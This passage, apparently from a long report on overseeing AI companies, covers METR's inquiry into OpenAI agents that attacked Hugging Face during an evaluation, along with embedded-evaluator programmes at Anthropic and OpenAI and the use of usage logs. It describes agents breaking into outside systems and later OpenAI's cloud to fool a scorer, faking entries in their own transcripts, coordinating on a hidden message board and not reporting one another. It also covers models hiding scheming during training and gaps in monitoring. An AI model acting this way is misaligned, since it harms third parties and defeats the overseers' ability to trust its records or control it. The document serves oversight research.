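| Reasoning, concealment and collaboration | yes, for the same dates |
| Safeguards | they could report which were off, but not judge how well the rest worked |
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | no |
| Whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern | no |
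| How training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it | no |

OpenAI chose the dates and could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR used about $400,000 in free API credits for the analysis. An air-accident investigator can normally decide what to examine and demand the evidence, but METR needed OpenAI's agreement for both.

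OpenAI mentions the inquiry only briefly in its technical report, so the details of the terms come from METR.

### Three visits and the missing transcripts

The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had built. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August.

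Over the three visits, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't send questions to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, which fits the statement in its technical report that it stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. Stopping use of a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

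OpenAI reports that it had shut down all work with this family of models by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint, which it shut down on 29 July. A company can therefore answer honestly but incompletely when an overseer asks which models it is running internally.

On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts covered the whole attack. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they found transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

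For the third visit, OpenAI chose transcripts by a simpler rule, which METR could describe and check. It supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

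Comparing two records of the same events is a good way to check a company's selection. It can still miss agents that communicated somewhere else, and METR found a few that did. OpenAI supplied both records, so the comparison would also miss anything OpenAI had removed from both, although METR saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts.

The extra visits greatly affected the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main findings.

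### Reading the transcripts with AI

About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million-token transcript, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. For each kind of behaviour they cared about, such as deceiving people, the model went through every transcript in pieces. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked excerpts against the transcripts. They ran 12 such searches on the full set.

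To make this possible, OpenAI had to turn off its cybersecurity filters for the investigators, because the filters initially interfered with the analysis, and raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI redacted the exact length of the transcripts, but if they averaged 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 of them 12 times would take about 33 hours at the original limit and just over three hours at the final one. Each visit lasted two days, so the limit largely determined how much the investigators could examine.

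METR warns that the AI readers were often unreliable, for three reasons.

The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly, and the investigators didn't have time to use much of the material from several searches.

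GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

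The third problem is that the AI reader might have lied. The reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would probably refuse to send raw transcripts to a rival. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would keep the transcripts inside the company, though it might be a weaker reader.

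The investigation's account of the order of events is much more reliable than its estimates of how common a motive was. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as clock readings that agents had seen. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, and its typical error was 12 seconds. The estimated share of agents that showed interest in tampering with their transcripts varied from at least 20% under a strict definition to about 50% under looser ones.

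METR thinks careful people with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in six days.

### Where METR's findings differ from OpenAI's

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. Fortune (2026) had given a different explanation in July, reporting that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation as Fortune.

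The evidence about the agents' motives comes partly from an AI reader, which examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The results are good evidence that the agents had both motives, but weaker evidence about which mattered more.

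The two reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of the agents' tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden program had replaced the command. OpenAI and METR may have meant different things, since METR found no case where an agent rewrote earlier entries in its transcript. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't resolve the difference.

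All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out subtler false entries, so an overseer who relies on transcripts to find misbehaviour should compare some of them with records that the agents can't reach.

The investigators also looked for agents that tried to alert a person. Among the roughly 700 agents that took part, they found between three and six that considered it and none that did so, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A company can't count on its agents to report each other.

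### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI let the investigators read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the raw reasoning of a secret model, but allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of that reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had included more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the model and how much computing the agents could use. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is better than METR's November review of Anthropic, which was much more heavily redacted.

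The investigators also held back somewhat. METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

The transcripts stayed with OpenAI between visits, and the company sent the investigators their draft and some supporting material so they could keep writing. This protected OpenAI's secrets, but the investigators couldn't go back to the evidence when a question came up. METR says in several places that it couldn't confirm a detail because the investigators had already left.

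### Questions about causes and warnings

The investigators could examine how the agents misbehaved during one week of one evaluation, but they could explain far less about how OpenAI had let it happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. For example, OpenAI says that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and that the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. METR couldn't assess this decision because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the inquiry, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents.

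The root cause was the largest part of METR's proposal that OpenAI left out. OpenAI says its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they weren't meant to use, and that this probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but METR wasn't allowed to check them as part of this inquiry.

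The agents' activity also continued after 13 July, the last day the investigators could examine. OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems on 19 July. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model used material left from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to the software store that had hosted the message board. METR's answer about which models took part doesn't cover this model, because the question concerned only the attack on Hugging Face.

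The later break-in may also have compromised evidence from the earlier week. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete its contents. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change much, but it couldn't check because it had no transcripts of the later break-in.

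## Evaluators working inside the company: Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks, months or indefinitely, with some of the access its employees have. By contrast, the people who investigated the Hugging Face breach could read OpenAI's records only in its offices, and OpenAI decided when they could come back. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic had given a team desks and laptops. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, on terms that critics consider much weaker than its promise.

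### What the two chief executives promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper that the research organisation GovAI published nine days later, he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. Amodei said outsiders needed such access to verify that companies follow their stated safety practices. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

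Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser, because a company could keep it by commissioning an ordinary audit.

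Both companies had already run small trials. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the OpenAI visit. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. At both companies, the visitors found gaps in the systems that monitor AI agents, including some they could hardly have found without inside knowledge.

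### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains the reasoning behind its programme. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see this information instead and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

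Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists four things that Anthropic says an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The expertise includes understanding how tests go wrong when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators put examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

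CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
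- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Clubic.

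Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter to safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators should check whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its chain of thought, because that would make the written reasoning less useful as a warning. METR could test for this without knowing the architecture, but it would need to know that there was a change worth testing.

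Anthropic's redaction right is narrower here than it was for METR's November report on the pace of the company's research, from which Anthropic could withhold any non-public information. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that project was separate from the embedded programme, Boston 25 News reports. The narrower right has not yet had a comparable test.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible. Each of the four organisations covers a different subject.

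Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which reproduces much of the companies' announcements. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests don't bring subversion out.
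3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, since a company that can't detect attempts would also report none.

Evaluators have good reason to study training as well as the finished model, because a test of the released version might miss scheming that was visible earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites earlier work by Apollo in which scheming grew during training and then became hidden, because the model stopped spelling out its reasoning or learned to phrase it innocently. In one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and read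 the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, on monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

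Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge OpenAI's alignment tests. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will start in early December and stay for six weeks. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with the raw chain of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Both organizations intend to do a deeper assessment in early 2027.

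Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The work sounds more like consulting than oversight, and thezvi describes it similarly.

### The terms compared

The table sets METR's place at Anthropic beside the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are most detailed.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
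|---|---|---|---|
| Length | ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | four months | six weeks |
| What evaluators see | roughly what the company's risk teams see | material for four agreed claims, on agreed models and dates | a few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can hold back | customer data, privileged information, architecture | material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | any extra access that Transluce requests |
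| Publication | no veto | own conclusions, in two reports | editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | narrow categories fixed in advance | confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Protest | can publicly dispute redactions | can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | can say so if restrictions affected its conclusions |

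The difference in redaction rights is larger than it looks, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. A right to redact non-public information therefore covers nearly all the evidence. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to cut material simply because it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable fact about a company's internal systems will usually be confidential too, so the company could cite confidentiality instead.

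Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's standard terms for outside testers have a similar effect. These models matter most to an overseer interested in internal use, because no customer or independent researcher can examine them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so someone outside OpenAI's management will read them.

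Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was off for a week in October, Apollo can report the gap if it finds a log that shows it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

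OpenAI has a fair argument for some rule like this, because people misremember, and an engineer may speak confidently about another team's work. But the rule most restricts facts that nobody wrote down, which are the main reason to interview people. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something won't know whether it concerned a trivial fault or a serious one.

The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should in one respect, because Anthropic has so far granted its best terms to only one organisation. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything, while Apollo and Transluce can publish their conclusions without OpenAI's approval.

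### The risk to trade secrets

The GovAI paper argues that an evaluator working on site poses less risk to the weights than one with remote access. Remote access depends on passwords and keys that cross the internet, and stolen credentials are one of the most common ways that attackers get into an organisation's systems. METR, for example, has had a key stolen. An evaluator who works on a company laptop in a company office, with their activity logged, poses about the same risk to the weights as a new employee with the same permissions.

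Know-how is harder to protect. Evaluators may overhear conversations, see systems outside their subject, or hear worries that staff haven't taken to their managers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests screening evaluators' notes before the notes leave the building, seating evaluators away from unrelated work, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. It argues that with strict enough rules of this kind, evaluators might carry less know-how to rivals than employees do.

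The European Central Bank already takes similar precautions. Its inspectors use lockable offices inside the bank they are examining, and they can read the bank's systems but not change them.

Companies also have legal worries, because American courts can order them to hand over reports that outsiders wrote about their failures. One court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's analysis of a data breach. OpenAI may feel this risk strongly. California's attorney general sued the company in the week it announced its programme, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. An assessor's unpublished report would be an obvious document for the state to request.

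### The argument over secrecy

In the week that Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In a follow-up carried by CNA, Reuters said the companies feared that findings could leak trade secrets. One unnamed source said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Another said the main sticking point was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk.

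The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the request for openness about redactions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo conflict with the request for private interviews. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but can talk only to those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

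In the report on Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed.

Employees may also hesitate to tell Apollo something awkward because they fear being fired. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi argues that, whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others from speaking to outsiders.

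The three researchers see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised them much more. As dismissed employees, the three aren't neutral witnesses, but Transluce, which is taking part in the programme, agrees that its access falls short of an employee's.

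OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson said the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice, according to Boise State Public Radio, which carried NPR's report. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

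The point about standards is true, and Anthropic has said the same. It explains why the two companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI's terms differ from Altman's promise. It is clear without an industry standard that OpenAI's employees can read its internal messages. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has also laid some groundwork for a standard by publishing minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under.

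thezvi welcomes the four assessments as useful work by credible groups, but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That was Amodei's main reason for wanting evaluators inside companies. OpenAI says this is only the first phase, and linked the programme to the White House Accord. It may well satisfy the Accord.

### Seven questions about how to design an assessment

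The GovAI paper breaks the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions, and gives a recommendation for each.

1. What do evaluators examine? At a minimum, the paper wants them to cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions limit those agents, and whether models stay aligned during training and use.
2. How do they gather information? They can use the company's systems, talk to its people and read its documents. The paper recommends all three, with access equal to that of employees who assess similar risks. The company should have to give a specific reason for refusing a request.
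3. How long do they stay? The choices are a fixed period, a period that ends when they have answered the agreed questions, or a continuous presence. The paper recommends the last.
4. When do they come, if they aren't there continuously? The company can invite them when it likes, or they can come on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced. A company that chooses the moment may choose one when it expects good results.
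5. What does the contract say? It should settle access, security, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection, such as a promise not to sue them for testing in good faith.
6. What does the public learn? This could be nothing, the bare fact of a review, a summary or a detailed report. The paper asks for detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow rights of redaction.
7. Who hears about serious problems? The paper recommends a named senior employee responsible for safety and then the board or another oversight body. In time, it would add a government body for cases that the company fails to deal with.

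METR's position at Anthropic is close to the recommendations on access and duration. OpenAI's agreements fall well short on duration, but they do better on escalation than the criticism might suggest, since Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo's two reports in four months would also roughly match the quarterly pace.

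The drawback of almost every strict option in the paper is that a company may refuse to take part. Unannounced visits are common in food safety and drug manufacturing, where the law requires companies to let inspectors in, but an AI company can decline them. The paper acknowledges that voluntary assessments may expose well-intentioned companies to bad publicity while shielding those that stay out.

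The paper suggests that an exit clause, which lets a company leave before publication, could encourage participation. It probably could, but readers would then see a skewed sample of results. The paper recognises this cost and doesn't recommend such a clause.

### How much confidence an assessment supports

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how sure the auditor can be of its conclusion. Level 1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions of the model through an API and sees a limited amount of non-public information about it.

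Level 2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditor has grey-box access and can remove all of a model's safeguards to examine the underlying model. It also reads unredacted safety arguments, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and information on past incidents. It interviews staff in several parts of the company. Some of the monitoring is continuous.

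By these descriptions, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to level 1 in length and breadth, although its access to an internal-only model and training transcripts goes beyond that level. Apollo's four months and its access to checkpoints and training records look more like level 2, but only for its four claims. METR's team at Anthropic could plausibly reach level 2 across much of the company. None of these agreements provides for the full accounting of computing power that level 3 requires.

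### Why people inside can reach all six questions

Testing a model, reading a document and checking a signed hash each answer one or two of the six internal-use questions. The answers to the others are in the tools and conversations that employees use every day, which an embedded evaluator has access to.

A visiting evaluator who asks which models run inside the company gets a list, while one with a staff account can see which models are available to colleagues and notice when people talk about one that isn't on the list. Secrecy and oversight conflict most directly here, because seating evaluators away from unrelated work protects trade secrets but would also make it easier to hide a project from them.

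Evaluators inside the company can study the capabilities and tendencies of checkpoints from the middle of training as well as the final model. They can read the settings that decide which systems an agent may use, look up who approved each change, and try a forbidden action in a controlled test to see whether the system stops it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet tried an outside assessment of agents' permissions in this way. Anthropic has reported that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes (sealed-off environments). An embedded evaluator could ask how the company decides which ones.

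In its earlier review, METR compared surveys, spending and benchmark scores from Anthropic to learn how much of the research was done by agents. An embedded team can also sit in the meeting where researchers decide which experiments to give to agents, and check afterwards who did the work. It can follow a report of misbehaviour from the first alert to the person who reviewed it and see how long that took. It can tell whether the model it tested is still in use, because the team will be there when the company replaces the model. The hash in an enclave's signed statement would show that something had changed, but an evaluator on site can ask an engineer what changed and why.

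The agreed scope determines how much of this evaluators actually examine. METR's access at Anthropic could cover all six questions, except for anything in the excluded categories. OpenAI's announced subjects mostly concern how models behave and whether anyone would notice. None covers which models staff use, what permissions the agents hold or how much research the agents do.

### Too few people, chosen and housed by the company

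Six people is a small team for a company that runs agents around the clock. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts the team with the resident examiners at large banks, who have rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

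He is probably right. Six people doing nothing else could together read only about five million-token transcripts in a working week. They will have to let AI models do most of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did, with the same risk of errors.

American nuclear plants have as few as two resident inspectors each, but a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's internal models, and its inspectors can check it against detailed regulations. An evaluator at an AI company also has to decide what to look for. More evaluators would help, but few organisations have the skills. METR is due to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI while it continues its other reviews.

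The host company also controls the conditions. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's staff, provides the devices and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce has arranged to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Evaluators can stay only as long as the company allows. After the summer exercise at OpenAI, the company said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. A permanent team could check them, but it would also need the company's continued consent.

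Evaluators who share an office for a long time with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. The GovAI paper proposes reducing this risk by rotating staff or having colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings. Anthropic's secrecy rules make the second remedy difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded METR team is doing. The outsiders best placed to notice that the team had become too trusting may therefore be unable to read its work.

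The prospect of a job at the company is another source of pressure on evaluators. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The paper recommends similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, though it warns that they could make recruitment harder. There are so few experts that excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical.

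The outside evaluators also differ in their financial ties to the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, as thezvi notes. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire isn't at arm's length from a client that considered buying it.

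Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is the clearest commercial relationship. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has reasons beyond this contract to want Anthropic's models to look safe.

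*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund, so an evaluator's income would depend less on pleasing the company it examines. But a fund would solve only part of the problem if each company could still choose its own evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now.

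## Learning about use from usage and compute records

A handful of embedded evaluators can't read everything a company's agents write, but they can answer some questions about internal use by having software count records the company already keeps. Usage logs hold the text of each session and details such as which model handled it. Compute records list which chips ran which jobs, and for how long. An overseer could ask for totals from both without receiving the weights.

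### The Anthropic Insights pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (26 August 2026) described a pilot in which three outside teams studied Claude's users without seeing any conversations. The teams came from METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Each received results from its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data.

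The tool is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic's researchers also use. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in *Clio* in 2024, under its earlier name. A researcher writes a question, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the question has fixed answers, software counts them. If it is open-ended, software groups similar answers into clusters and Claude writes a description of each. The researcher gets the descriptions and the number of conversations each one covers.

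Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out how each study ran:

1. The team proposed its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped to put them in a form the tool could handle.
2. Anthropic tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, so that the team could check Claude's answers against the text.
3. The team revised its questions, and Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final version.
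4. Anthropic ran the questions on its users' conversations, on its own servers. The software dropped clusters with too few conversations or accounts, or merged them with others.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and altered or removed some.
6. The team had about 60 days to analyse the results, after which Anthropic checked the write-up for accuracy.

Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated wording specific to that project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies, but the appendix doesn't give the current minimum.

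The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's open-ended clusters, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. It cut descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards but mostly kept descriptions of what they were trying to do. It also withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading answers.

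### What the teams found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the Stanford results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They asked Claude to rate the stakes of each conversation. Of those it could assess, it rated 56% as consequential or high-stakes, meaning mistakes would affect other people or be hard to undo. In 72% of conversations a person led the work and Claude assisted, and in 18% Claude did the work with little or no human input.

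Anthropic's post describes the first result as "over half of Claude conversations" involving consequential tasks. But 34% of conversations contained no task to rate. If the 56% figure excludes them, as the word "assessable" in the paper suggests, about 37% of all conversations involved consequential tasks.

Shao and colleagues also checked the ratings only lightly. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team then rewrote the prompts until they all matched. This shows mainly that the prompts fitted those ten conversations. A later check measured how evenly the answers were spread over the available categories. It can detect questions that Claude always answers the same way, but a model that chose labels at random would pass it easily.

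The other two teams have only early results. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so Claude could have influenced the users or the reverse. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before and after a model release. It compared actual task times to Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI, and found that newer models seemed to save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers.

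### The pilot contains no internal use

The pilot sampled conversations only from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, Anthropic's plans for individuals. It excluded business customers and API users, and its Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Some Anthropic employees may have personal accounts, but the results don't separate them from other users. An overseer therefore can't learn from the pilot how Anthropic uses Claude in its own research.

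*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) combined a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and internal Claude Code records. Over six months, the number of actions Claude Code typically took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20. The share of use that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share that went to designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%. These figures are old, since the best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But they reveal nothing about how the models work, and Anthropic chose to publish them, so a company would find it hard to argue that such figures must stay secret from an overseer.

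### Putting questions to agents' logs

An overseer could use the same method on a company's internal agents. It would write questions with fixed answers, and the company's software would return weekly counts. For instance:

- Who started the session: a person, a timer or another agent?
- Which model ran it?
- Did the agent change code that trains or monitors a model?
- Did it launch an experiment, and had a person chosen that experiment?
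- Did it ask for access that the system refused?

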